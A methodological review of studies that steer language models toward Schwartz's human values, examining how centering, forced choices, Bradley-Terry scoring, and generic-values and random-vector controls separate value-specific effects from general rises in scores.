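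Abootorabi and colleagues also conclude that steering suppresses opposed values. Their published results can't establish this, because all three measures use the centered matrix and the paper does not report the raw transfers. If steering toward tradition raised conformity by 9 points and stimulation by 3, the centered entries could match the circle perfectly even though stimulation went up. Abootorabi and colleagues have released code for the transfer test, so other researchers could rerun it and report the raw changes.

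There are two reasons to expect steering to raise the scores for every value in this test. Abootorabi and colleagues describe the comparison answers as value-neutral, so a model that became more likely to choose value-laden answers would improve on all 20 values. In the Touché23-ValueEval items, the fitting answer also always supports the proposal in the question, and the comparison answer doesn't. A language model wrote the comparison answers, following instructions such as to dispute the proposal's cost, cite a case where it failed or point out side effects. Asked whether schools should require uniforms, for example, the model might choose between an answer that praises order and one that objects to the expense. A vector that made the model more likely to agree with proposals would therefore also raise the score for every value.

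The answers also differ in who wrote them, since people wrote most of the fitting ones. Rewording both answers with the same model didn't change the circle correlations much, so style probably doesn't explain the vectors' arrangement. But the reworded answers still differ in whether they support or oppose a proposal, and Abootorabi and colleagues report this check for the vectors but not for the transfers. Two-way centering removes any effect that all the values share equally, but the target gains in the table are uncentered, so an unknown part of CAA's 11.7-point gain may come from a preference for value-laden or favourable answers.

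Researchers could use the average of the 20 vectors as a generic-values control by adding it alone to the model, at the usual strength, and scoring all 20 values. If the scores rose by 8 points on average, most of an 11.7-point gain in a target value would not be specific to that value. Researchers should also report the raw change for directly opposed values as a mean, because single entries would be too noisy. With 10 per cent of 200 items, each value has only 20 test questions, so one changed answer would move an entry by 5 points.

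A real fall in an opposed value would be hard to produce. When Kim and colleagues set targets for five values at once, prompts to reject a value mostly weakened the model's support for it without making the model oppose it. Steering toward tradition doesn't mention stimulation, so it could easily have a weaker effect on stimulation than a prompt to reject it would.

### A complete matrix for GPT-4o

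*Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) publishes every entry of a 10 × 10 matrix without subtracting row or column means. Its benchmark contains 520 pairs of a real user query and a possible response. People rated how similar each response was to their own thoughts on a six-point scale and filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. A pair counts toward a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that value. Models then rate the same responses on the same scale. Han, Choi and colleagues steered GPT-4o with a system prompt that said "You value" followed by the name and definition of one value.

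Steering toward power raised power by 0.55 and its neighbour achievement by 0.49, while universalism, on the opposite side of the circle, fell by 1.10. A uniform rise can't produce changes in both directions. However, Han, Choi and colleagues center each value score on GPT-4o's average rating over all the items, so the raw rating for universalism may not have fallen. Either way, power gained 1.65 points relative to universalism.

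The rest of the matrix broadly follows the circle. The table shows the average change, calculated from the published entries, for each number of steps between the steered value and the scored value.

| Steps around the circle | 0 (target) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (opposite) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change | +0.47 | +0.22 | +0.07 | −0.02 | −0.23 | −0.18 |

Every row and column contributes equally to each average, so neither a general rise nor a value that rises easily can create the decline. The decline could still be an artefact of the scoring, because a response that correlates with both power and achievement in people counts toward both scores, which makes neighbouring values rise together automatically.

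Individual rows are much less orderly. In six of the ten, some other value rose more than the target. Steering toward security raised security by 0.56 but raised self-direction, its opposite, by 0.84. Han, Choi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o behaved as the theory predicts and list several opposed pairs that fit, but they omit security and self-direction.

They also found that steering toward benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 and security by 1.08, and they infer that GPT-4o lacks a deep understanding of benevolence. Another of their experiments suggests a different explanation. They gave GPT-4o 25 demographic profiles, such as an age group, a religion or an income, in the same prompt format. None of the profiles named a value, but every one raised security (by 0.33 on average) and lowered benevolence (by 0.45 on average).

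Those demographic profiles can serve as a rough control for the effect of having any profile. Relative to their average, the benevolence prompt raised benevolence by 0.56 and security by 0.75. Security still rose more, but the failure looks much less striking. The same adjustment shrinks the fall in universalism under the power prompt from 1.10 to 0.76, because the demographic profiles lowered universalism by an average of 0.34. The control is rough because a profile such as "Protestant" is associated with particular values. A neutral profile or a generic-values prompt would be better.

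### Persona prompts in both directions

Hyland, Newsham and Prince also steered with personas in *Exploring the Manifestation of Schwartz's Basic Human Values in Large Language Models*, including a neutral one and reversed ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini the 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of 21 personas. A typical persona was an individual who values tradition, "characterised by humble, custom, practice", and its reversed version didn't value tradition. The neutral persona was "a neutral individual".

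The questionnaire splits some of the ten values into finer scales, and Hyland and colleagues tested 17 scales against the neutral persona. Every persona moved its own scales in the intended direction. The t-values ranged from 19.8 to 155.2 for the ordinary personas and from −33.4 to −102.9 for the reversed ones. A t-value divides a difference by its uncertainty, so a model that gives nearly the same answers in all 300 runs will produce a large t-value even for a modest change.

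The t-tests cover only the target scales, so a persona can pass by rating every value low. The reversed achievement persona answered nearly every item on the questionnaire with one of the two lowest ratings. It was "characterised by state, incapable, stupid", because Hyland and colleagues chose descriptive words by automatic similarity. They call the persona unsuccessful in an appendix, but it passed the target test with a t-value of −50.7. It also passed a comparison with human data that used centered scores, because a flat profile still puts achievement lower, relative to the other values, than people typically do.

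Hyland and colleagues' other analyses give better evidence of structured change. Personas for conformity, security and tradition produced answers similar to those of the reversed personas for stimulation and self-direction, which lie opposite them on the circle of values. When all the runs were pooled, power correlated negatively with humility, and self-direction correlated negatively with conformity and tradition. Hyland and colleagues mention centering only for the comparison with people. If the pooled scores were raw, centering can't have produced the negative correlations, and they are hard to explain by a change that only moved all the values up or down together.

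The model answered all 57 items in one reply, so its score on a value that was not steered may reflect answers that fit one coherent character rather than a separate effect of steering on that value. Putting each value's items in a separate prompt would prevent this.

### Counting side effects without their direction

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, compared the side effects of two steering methods on 17 values, including resilience, empathy and aesthetics, in two small models. One method gave the model a role with a name, gender, job and personality type. The other used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and amplified one feature a hundredfold at the words "your values" in the prompt.

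Role prompts changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma-2B and 7.7 in Llama3-8B, while single features changed only 4.3 and 4.2. Kang and colleagues conclude that features steer more precisely. But amplifying a feature at two words may be a weaker intervention than assigning a new identity, and a weaker intervention would change fewer values even if it were no more selective. Comparing the two methods when they increase the target value by the same amount would separate strength from precision.

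Kang and colleagues also built a causal graph for each model, which predicts which values should change when another does. Values that these graphs predicted would change did so in 57 to 74 per cent of cases, depending on the model and method, compared with 46 to 56 per cent for values predicted to stay the same. For comparison, they had GPT-4o draw a graph guided by Schwartz's theory. The values it predicted would change did so less often than the others, in 43 to 51 per cent of cases compared with 50 to 60 per cent. This is weak evidence against Schwartz's circle, because most of the 17 values aren't among his ten and the graph was GPT-4o's own interpretation of the theory.

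These frequencies can't distinguish a general rise from a priority shift because they record only whether a value's score differs from its unsteered score, and one changed answer is enough to make it differ. A row in which all 17 values rose by the same amount would count as 16 side effects, and so would a row in which half rose and half fell. Kang and colleagues did record the direction of change for individual features, and they report that each feature's effect varied across values, which is some evidence against a purely general effect.

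### Testing for a general rise directly

Pan and colleagues built their evaluation around the comparison that target-only studies omit. A judge model sees a steered and an unsteered answer to the same question and decides which places more emphasis on a given value. The target effect is how often it picks the steered answer when asked about the target, and spillover is how often it does so when asked about the other values. Their main score is the difference:

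net steering effect = target effect − spillover

This is the contrast between the target and the mean of the other values, applied to the judge's choices. Both parts have a natural zero point at 50 per cent, where steering made no difference. The results below are for Llama-3.2-3B with 200 questions about climate change.

| Steering | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
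| Original vectors | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected for overlap | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Uncorrected steering did not, on average, increase the emphasis on the other values. Spillover was 49.4 per cent, and a uniform increase would push it above 50 per cent. This doesn't fit Pan and colleagues' description of uncorrected steering as increasing the emphasis on all values uniformly. The target effect is small too, so the low net effect reflects weak steering more than a general rise.

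Their correction mixes the vectors so that the combined vector has no component along the vectors for the other values. In theory, this should leave those values unchanged, but the judge found less emphasis on them than in the unsteered answers. Of the eight-point improvement in the net effect, less than two points come from more emphasis on the target and the rest from less emphasis on the other values. The net figure alone does not show this split. The other values may lose emphasis because an answer has limited room, so giving more of it to one value leaves less for the others.

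The overlap between the vectors therefore predicted changes in the text poorly. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found the same on a much larger scale in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three models toward about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness and concision, and had a judge score every answer on 67 behaviours. Similarity between vectors explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects. A typical significant side effect changed scores by 0.20 to 0.25 on a four-point scale. Random vectors of the same kind changed them by only about 0.007, so adding just any vector doesn't produce such changes.

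A single pattern explained about 64 per cent of the variation in Ong and colleagues' matrices, whereas the main pattern in unsteered answers explained only 9 to 10 per cent. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate, with more initiative and explanation, or terser. The study measured behaviours rather than values, but a similar pattern in value steering could easily look like a general rise across values.

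Two-way centering would not fully remove such a pattern, because it assumes that row and column effects add, and they may multiply. Suppose one vector pushes three times as hard as another, and one value responds twice as strongly as another. The raw matrix is then [1, 2; 3, 6], which contains no effect specific to any pair of vector and value. Centering turns it into [0.5, −0.5; −0.5, 0.5], which looks like a trade-off between the two values. With 20 values, this could imitate the circle if neighbouring values also happened to respond similarly to any push.

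Ong and colleagues also found that side effects often depend on the direction of steering. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18 to 26 per cent. For example, steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Distance on the circle can't predict such cases, because it is the same in both directions. In GPT-4o's value matrix, too, steering toward benevolence raised tradition by 0.21, but steering toward tradition lowered benevolence by 0.75. Researchers therefore have to steer toward each value in a pair to measure both effects.

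## Making the model choose between values

A general rise is a problem mainly because researchers score each value separately. In a forced choice, the model must pick one option over another. Suppose it has to recommend either a family ceremony or a once-in-a-lifetime trip. If steering makes both options more attractive by the same amount, its recommendation stays the same.

The rise cancels only if both options express values. It doesn't cancel in Abootorabi and colleagues' test, where the alternative answer is value-neutral.

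### Ranking, pairs and best-worst scaling

In most early research on values, people ranked a list from most to least important. Ranking ten values orders all 45 pairs at once, but it is harder than rating and doesn't show how much more important one value is than another. Asking about each pair separately takes 45 questions but can reveal contradictions that a ranking can't, such as choosing tradition over security, security over stimulation, and stimulation over tradition.

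Best-worst scaling is a compromise in which respondents see a small set of values and pick the most and least important. With six values, the two answers settle 9 of the 15 pairs, because the most important value ranks above the other five and the least important also ranks below the remaining four.

Lee, Soutar and Louviere, in *An Alternative Approach to Measuring Schwartz's Values*, compared this format with ratings in an online panel in Western Australia. They randomly assigned 202 people to the Schwartz Value Survey, the older questionnaire built on abstract terms, and 404 people to 11 best-worst sets. A value's best-worst score is the number of times a person picked it as most important minus the number of times they picked it as least important, with the difference divided by the number of times the value appeared.

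Respondents also reported how often they performed 20 behaviours, two for each value. A behaviour should correlate mainly with its own value and that value's neighbours. Correlations with many other values would suggest a response style.

| Result | Raw ratings | Ratings adjusted for personal averages | Best-worst scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the predicted order around the circle (1 is perfect) | 0.73 | Not reported | 0.99 |
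| Significant correlations with behaviours that belong to other, non-neighbouring values | 55 | 7 | 8 |

Best-worst scores did about as well as adjusted ratings on behaviour, which suggests that the two methods remove much the same thing. The best-worst task also took 12 minutes less on average. Its better fit to the circle is harder to interpret, because it was compared with raw ratings and used only the three most reliable items for each value.

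The method loses elevation, just as centering does, although Lee and colleagues say it loses no information. Respondents choose one best and one worst in every set, so the scores are ipsative, and the ten averages in the paper add up to −0.01.

### From choices to strengths

The simplest way to score choices is to count wins. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) does this for everyday dilemmas, dividing the number of times a model prefers one value to another by the number of dilemmas in which both occur. Win counts are ipsative too, because each win for one value is a loss for another. They can also mislead if some values are mostly paired with values that rarely win.

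The Bradley-Terry model allows for the strength of the opponents. It gives each value i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

Kim and colleagues use an equivalent formula to rank texts. Only the gap between two strengths matters, and a gap of 0 means an even split. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which ranks language models on marketing ideas, the gap between the top and bottom models is 0.45, so the top model should win about 61 per cent of their contests.

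Thurstonian models work similarly but assume that each value's strength varies between occasions, following a normal distribution. The respondent chooses whichever value is stronger at that moment.

Suppose an unsteered model chooses security over tradition in 73 of 100 dilemmas, and tradition over stimulation in 62 of 100. The gaps are ln(73/27), or about 1.0, and ln(62/38), or about 0.5. Security should therefore be 1.5 above stimulation, and the model should choose it over stimulation in 82 of 100 dilemmas. If the model chooses it in only 50, a single scale does not describe the three values well. The table shows what three kinds of steering would do to these choices.

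| Choice | Unsteered | All strengths rise by 1 | Only tradition rises by 1 | All gaps double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition over security | 27% | 27% | 50% | 12% |
| Tradition over stimulation | 62% | 62% | 82% | 73% |
| Security over stimulation | 82% | 82% | 82% | 95% |

The uniform rise has no effect, as intended. But a proportional rise, which multiplies every strength by the same number, widens the gaps between values. In the last column, the model has become more decisive without changing the order of its values. A researcher who tested tradition only against stimulation would see a rise from 62 to 73 per cent and might report a shift toward tradition. That would be wrong, because tradition fell against security. Tests should therefore compare the target value with both stronger and weaker values.

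### Recovering absolute levels

Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change any of the probabilities, so choices alone can't show how strong a value is in absolute terms. In the table above, the column in which only tradition rises would look identical if security and stimulation had both fallen by 1 instead. Researchers therefore have to fix the zero point by convention. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026), for example, represents values by numbers inside a model and requires those numbers to sum to zero.

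Recovering a value's absolute strength requires an extra assumption. One possibility is to include an option such as saving $100 and assume that steering doesn't change how much the model values it. If the model then chooses tradition over saving $100 more often after steering, tradition has become stronger in absolute terms, unless steering has made the model care less about money.

Brown and Maydeu-Olivares took another approach for questionnaires that people fill in. Their Thurstonian model uses the fact that some statements reflect a trait more strongly than others, or reflect its low end. Suppose the appeal of a statement is λ times the strength of its value, so the choice depends on λ₁v₁ − λ₂v₂. If both values rise by g, this difference changes by

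(λ₁ − λ₂)g

The change is zero when the two statements reflect their values equally well (λ₁ = λ₂), as a test of priorities requires. When λ₁ and λ₂ differ, the choices carry information about absolute levels, but a general rise again affects the choices. Researchers would also have to assume that steering leaves the λs unchanged.

### Dilemmas scored by a judge

Han and colleagues tested their vectors on 2,973 dilemmas that GPT-4o wrote on 30 topics, such as work and parenting. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a colleague with problems at home to work overtime before a deadline. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered or unsteered answer expressed the target value more strongly, or whether they tied. By this measure, steering consistently increased expression of the target value, and prompted vectors increased it slightly more than unprompted ones.

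This scoring reintroduces the general rise, because the judge chooses between two answers, not between two values, and is told to consider only the target value. If steering toward benevolence made an answer more earnest about everything, the answer would probably win on benevolence, but it might also win if the judge were asked about achievement.

In the overtime dilemma, a small change to the answer may be enough to alter a judge's score. The unsteered model's suggestions are flexible hours, sharing out the work and perhaps extending the deadline. The steered model's suggestions are similar, but its answer starts with the statement that the team leader should not ask for overtime. A judge could fairly call the steered answer more benevolent, although both answers protect the colleague.

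Two details of the design add to the uncertainty. The prompt that generated the dilemmas names only the target value and leaves GPT-4o to supply the competing one. The judge's prompt, as printed, always puts the unsteered answer first, so a bias toward the second answer would make every vector appear to produce a gain. Agreement between GPT-4o-mini and three other judge models was moderate (kappa of 0.43 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

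Researchers would do better to ask the judge which course of action each answer recommends. They could then count how often steering changes the recommendation in each direction. They could also repeat the original comparison for the competing value, as Pan and colleagues did for off-target values.

### Differences between two scores

Che and Wu wrote requests that put two values in conflict, such as privacy and autonomy, and had a judge model rate from 0 to 100 how well each response preserved each value. They then subtracted one rating from the other, so anything that raises both ratings equally cancels out.

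For each of eight pairs of values, Qwen2.5-7B was steered toward one value and then toward the other. Vectors built from other pairs moved the difference between the ratings by an average of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for vectors fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 for random vectors. Individual random vectors sometimes had large effects, but the averages are good evidence that steering can change how a model resolves a conflict between values.

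Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Model vs. User*, apply a difference score to ten-turn conversations. They steered an assistant model toward one value, by prompt or by vector, while a second model played a user who pushed toward the same value or its opposite. After each turn, a linear probe, which is a formula trained to read values from activations, gave the assistant a score for each of Schwartz's ten values. The measure is

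relative alignment = standardised score for one value − standardised score for the opposing value

Liscio and colleagues tested universalism against power and self-direction against security. When the assistant and the user pushed toward opposing values, the side that matched the unsteered model's leaning prevailed in 39 of 48 cases. Success was often brief. In one condition, a prompt steered Qwen3-14B toward self-direction while the user pushed toward security. Self-direction led by 2.10 after the first turn, but its lead had dropped to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second.

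It is unclear what happened to the two values in that second turn. The invented scores below all produce a similar drop.

| Case | Self-direction | Security | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Self-direction falls | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Security rises | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Both rise, security by more | 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether one value rose, the other fell or both changed, and they suggest tracking each value separately in future. Their probe already produces both scores, so publishing them would answer the question. Forced choices can't answer it because they don't measure the level of each value.

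Standardising divides each score by how much that value's score typically varies. If security scores vary half as much as self-direction scores, an equal rise in both raw scores becomes twice as large for security after standardising, so it would look like a shift toward security.

### Benchmarks built from dilemmas

Other benchmarks give the model a dilemma and rank values by what it chooses. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called LitmusValues, with 3,000 dilemmas and 16 values such as privacy, care and truthfulness. In one dilemma, the model has to decide whether to play down another AI system's deception so that medical research can continue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas and listed the values that support each action.

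Each choice counts as a win for the values behind the chosen action. Chiu and colleagues convert the wins into Elo ratings, which come from chess and are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model. Privacy ranked first or second for all the flagship models they tested, while creativity, adaptability and learning ranked near the bottom. Care ranked in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 but tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

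Chiu and colleagues also asked two models to choose between values by name, with questions such as which of two was more important to uphold. The rankings correlated with those from the dilemmas at −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th by name and first in the dilemmas. Both tests force a choice, so elevation can't explain the disagreement, and removing it completely doesn't guarantee that a ranking will carry over to another test.

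The dilemma rankings are somewhat related to other behaviour. Across 28 models, a higher rating for privacy went with safer results on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests (correlation 0.51). For care, the correlation was −0.48. However, every dilemma is a choice between acting and not acting, and the prompt always lists acting first. A model that tends not to act would favour whichever values usually support not acting, and might also refuse more of HarmBench's requests.

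Several values can also support the same action. If the model reports a deceptive system, that choice may count toward truthfulness, professionalism and protection at once. A value can therefore get a high rating without affecting any decision, if it often appears alongside a more influential one.

In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took their conflicts from Schwartz's circle. They wrote scenarios for 12 pairs of opposing values and produced 1,440 questions, which they put to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. A judge rated each response on the values, and the researchers then subtracted each model's own average from its ratings. Because of this centering, the scores don't depend on the conflict alone.

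One experiment assigned the model a role on either side of a conflict, such as a security official or a civil-rights activist in a dispute over surveillance. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest when the role favoured it, lower with no role, and lowest when the role opposed it. If role-playing had only made the models express more of every value, both roles would have raised the score. The result is good evidence that the roles steered specific values, but the models were following instructions to argue for a side and might not give a user the same advice.

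### Order, desirability and scenario

A forced choice stops a model from agreeing with every value, but the model may still favour whichever option comes first. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, gave five models pairs of moral violations, each described in one sentence, and asked which was worse. The violations covered seven principles, including physical care, loyalty and sanctity, at six levels of severity. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from the models.

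Five models and six levels gave 30 sets to compare across the two orders. In 26 of them, reversing the order changed the ranking of the principles or the way the choices failed to form a ranking. In one set, Grok ranked violations of physical care as the worst of the seven in one order and second-least bad in the other. GPT-5.2 was the most stable model, but its results still changed in three of its six sets.

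One way to correct for order effects is to add a term for order to the Bradley-Terry model, as *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does for choices about healthcare services. Suppose a language model chooses tradition 80 per cent of the time when tradition comes first and 50 per cent when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and 0. Their average, 0.69, corresponds to choosing tradition 67 per cent of the time with no order effect. This correction assumes that order has the same effect on every pair. Steering might also change the order effect, so researchers should test both orders with and without steering.

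Wasson and colleagues' results also raise doubts about fitting a single scale of strengths. They had 60 sets of choices, counting the two orders separately. Only 36 fitted a single ranking, even when the language model needed to follow it just half the time on each pair, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. The Bradley-Terry and standard Thurstonian models are special cases of such mixtures, so they could fit at most 13 sets exactly. They may still be useful approximations, since even a small inconsistency rules out an exact fit. The language models also had to answer without reasoning first, which might have made their choices less consistent.

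Averaging hid these inconsistencies. When Wasson and colleagues pooled all the sets for each model, four of the five models seemed to have a coherent ranking, with physical care first and loyalty last. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. An average target gain over many dilemmas could likewise describe few of them well, so researchers should also report how many choices switched toward the target value and how many switched away.

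The options may also differ in how acceptable they are, whatever values they represent. People had rated the physical-care violations as more severe than the loyalty violations at every level, so the models may have ranked the violations by severity rather than by principle. In a value test, a model may choose a generous act over a selfish one because the generous act looks better, and the researcher may conclude that the model ranks benevolence above power.

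A fixed difference in desirability between two values matters less when researchers compare a steered model with the same model unsteered. But if steering makes the model more concerned to look good, benevolence gains more than power, and the comparison doesn't cancel that change. Researchers can write several dilemmas for each pair of values, so that the more admirable option sometimes serves one value and sometimes the other. A real shift toward power should appear in both kinds of dilemma.

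Choices also depend on the scenario. When Zhang and colleagues switched from a questionnaire to concrete conflicts, the models' scores for tradition rose by an average of 0.78 points relative to the other values, while those for conformity, its neighbour on the circle, fell by 0.99. Chiu and colleagues found that justice ranked 6.9 places higher when the outcome affected people than when it affected other AI systems. Researchers therefore need to test models in a range of settings before claiming that their priorities have shifted in general.

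## Comparing the scoring rules on one set of results

Suppose a researcher tries two methods, X and Y, for steering a model toward the value of power. A judge scores the replies from 0 to 10 on four values. The researcher also runs a generic-values control, a prompt that asks for value-laden answers without naming any value. All the scores below are invented.

| Condition | Power | Achievement | Universalism | Benevolence | Elevation |
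|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Generic-values control | 3 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Method X | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6.25 |
| Method Y | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |

The next table applies each scoring rule to power. Gains and changes are relative to the unsteered model.

| Score for power | Control | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gain | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| Raw gain minus the control's gain | 0 | +2 | +2 |
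| Centered gain | 0 | +1.25 | +2.75 |
| Change in contrast with the other three values | 0 | +1.67 | +3.67 |
| Change in the gap with universalism | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Share of the total (11.1% unsteered) | 13.6% | 20.0% | 26.3% |
| Change in centered log-ratio | +0.17 | +0.51 | +0.78 |
| Rank (last when unsteered) | Last | Last | Tied for first |

A study that scored only power would rate X and Y as equally effective. Subtracting the control's gain also leaves them tied, though it suggests that one of the three points comes from general value-laden language. The centered gain and the contrast separate them because both use the off-target scores. Under X, the other three values rise by an average of 1.33 points, so power gains 1.67 points relative to them. Under Y, they fall by an average of 0.67, so power's relative gain is 3.67.

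The control adds one point to every score, which leaves the centered scores and the contrast unchanged. But it raises power's share from 11.1 to 13.6 per cent, because shares stay the same only if every score rises by the same proportion. The same is true of log-ratios, which also show a small false gain.

Power moves closer to universalism under both methods, but it remains the lowest-scoring value under X and not under Y. How much X matters depends on how the scores translate into choices. If each point of difference between two values' scores adds 0.5 to the difference in their Bradley-Terry strengths, the model would choose power over universalism in 12 per cent of conflicts when unsteered or under the control, 27 per cent under X and 62 per cent under Y.

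None of these scores is near 10. If the scale's maximum were 7, universalism and benevolence would reach it under X, and part of X's gain could be a ceiling effect.

### A generic-values control

A good control matches the steering in everything except the named value. A control prompt keeps the same template and length but replaces "power" with a phrase such as "the values that matter here". For activation steering, researchers can build a vector from the model's activations under that generic prompt.

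Xu and Sun (2026) used a control of this kind in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They studied Kantian deontology, in which whether an act is right depends on the rule behind it, and act utilitarianism, in which it depends on the act's effect on people's welfare. They built a vector for each framework by comparing a model's activations when it was prompted to use that framework with its activations when it was prompted only for a decision and reasons. A judge model then scored each answer to a moral dilemma from 0 to 1 for each framework.

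Prompts separated the frameworks almost completely. In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a framework scored 0.74 to 0.98 higher when the model was prompted to use it than when prompted to use its rival. The vectors hardly separated the frameworks. Xu and Sun had decided in advance that a difference below 0.083 would be too small to be useful, and in their main experiment the upper confidence limits were no higher than 0.05. At the higher strength, the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced word-for-word identical answers 5 to 31 per cent of the time.

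The generic control, an instruction to apply some unnamed ethical framework, helps explain why. It shifted the activations in much the same direction as the part that the two vectors share. A filler paragraph with no moral content resembled the shared part less, and steering with the filler direction left both scores unchanged. The difference between the two frameworks made up only 5 to 8 per cent of each vector's squared length, so each vector mostly represented a request for ethical theory of some kind.

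Values may be easier to separate than ethical theories. The same construction did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, and power and universalism may be more like opposite tones than like two theories that both call for moral argument. Han and colleagues' vectors for power and benevolence had opposite effects on unethical choices in text-based games, so the two vectors can't be interchangeable. But neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, could easily fail the test.

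Xu and Sun's test compares a vector with one built in the same way for a competing target. For power and universalism, it would be

specificity = ½ × [(power score under the power vector − power score under the universalism vector) + (universalism score under the universalism vector − universalism score under the power vector)]

Any effect that both vectors have on a score cancels within the round brackets. One vector may also raise scores in general more than the other, and averaging the two differences cancels most of the resulting error. For example, if the power vector causes the larger general rise, the difference in power scores is too large and the difference in universalism scores is too small.

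A generic control may favour some targets over others. When Xu and Sun steered with only the shared part of the two vectors, the answers became more Kantian, and the shift was a seventh to a third of what prompting could achieve. A control prompt that asks for value-laden answers could also favour benevolence over power, so researchers should try several wordings and report the control's score for every value.

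Some steering effects do exceed those of a generic control. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) steered eight models toward moral choices and away from self-serving ones and compared the effect with that of a matched direction for favourable but nonmoral content. In almost all the models, the moral direction had an additional effect, whether the researchers added or subtracted it.

Researchers can also build the control into the vector. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) contrasted scenarios about each moral foundation, such as care or loyalty, with violations of social convention written in the same format. This should remove the general idea of breaking a norm but leave moral language of every kind in the vector. They also contrasted one foundation with the others, which should remove more of the shared moral language.

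### Random vectors of equal size

Adding any large vector to a model's activations disturbs its answers, sometimes considerably. Adding random vectors of equal size measures this effect. In *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026), a direction that separates rule-based from consequence-based moral questions shifted the log-odds between two answers by an average of 1.72, compared with 0.78 and 0.64 for two random vectors. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which tested steering in stories, a random direction lowered the rate of the target outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two strengths.

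Comparing a real steering vector only with the unsteered model can also understate its effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), random vectors lowered a judge model's ratings in all 20 runs across two tasks. On one of those tasks, the real vectors raised the average rating from 3.48 to 3.82, so the difference between real and random vectors was larger than that rise.

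One or two random vectors are too few to show the range of possible effects. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared 320 of them with a vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. None matched the real vector's effect of 4.23, but about one in twenty exceeded 2.35, more than half that effect. Luo and colleagues matched the vectors by how much they changed the model's word probabilities on unrelated prompts. Matching only their length isn't enough, because vectors of the same length can disturb a model to different degrees.

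They also ran a stricter control, rebuilding the vector 320 times from the same pairs of texts and choosing at random each time which text in a pair counted as the positive example. Four of the rebuilt vectors had a larger effect than the real one. But all four pointed in nearly the same direction as the real vector (cosine similarities above 0.80), so they don't show that an unrelated vector would have as large an effect.

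Even a clear win over random vectors doesn't rule out a general rise. The gain from a power vector may have three parts:

raw target gain = disturbance + general value-laden language + effect specific to power

A random vector's effect is only the disturbance, so subtracting it leaves the other two parts. In the invented data, the generic-values control would score higher than a random vector that changed nothing, even though it doesn't favour power. Xu and Sun make the same argument formally for their frameworks. A study therefore needs both controls.

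Off-target scores can't replace random vectors either. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) subtracted the effect on other moral foundations from the effect on the target foundation. The difference grew from 0.08 to 3.59 as the steering became 20 times stronger. But the study didn't test random vectors, so part of that growth could be an effect of steering with any vector.

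### Length, reversed requests and choices

Scoring every value in every condition, with both controls, would reveal most general rises. Matching reply lengths removes one common cause of them. Researchers should also include a condition that asks the model to reject power, or use reversed items if they use a questionnaire. The average change in universalism across the conditions that embrace and reject power then estimates the general rise.

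Choices between power and universalism can then confirm the result, but in multiple-choice questions, steering may change a model's preference for a letter rather than for the answer it stands for. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors from questions in which the letters A, B and C stood for taboo, normal and expected behaviour, then kept the vectors fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original assignment, which doesn't separate letter from meaning, steering changed the models' preference by 4.6 on a log-likelihood scale. Averaged over five new assignments, it changed the preference for the old letter by 3.4 and the preference for the old meaning by only 0.3.

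Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effects of random vectors, so this control doesn't solve the problem. For another set of social judgements, the vectors' effects depended more on an answer's meaning than on its letter. Researchers should reassign the letters after building a vector, or have the model state its recommendation in words.

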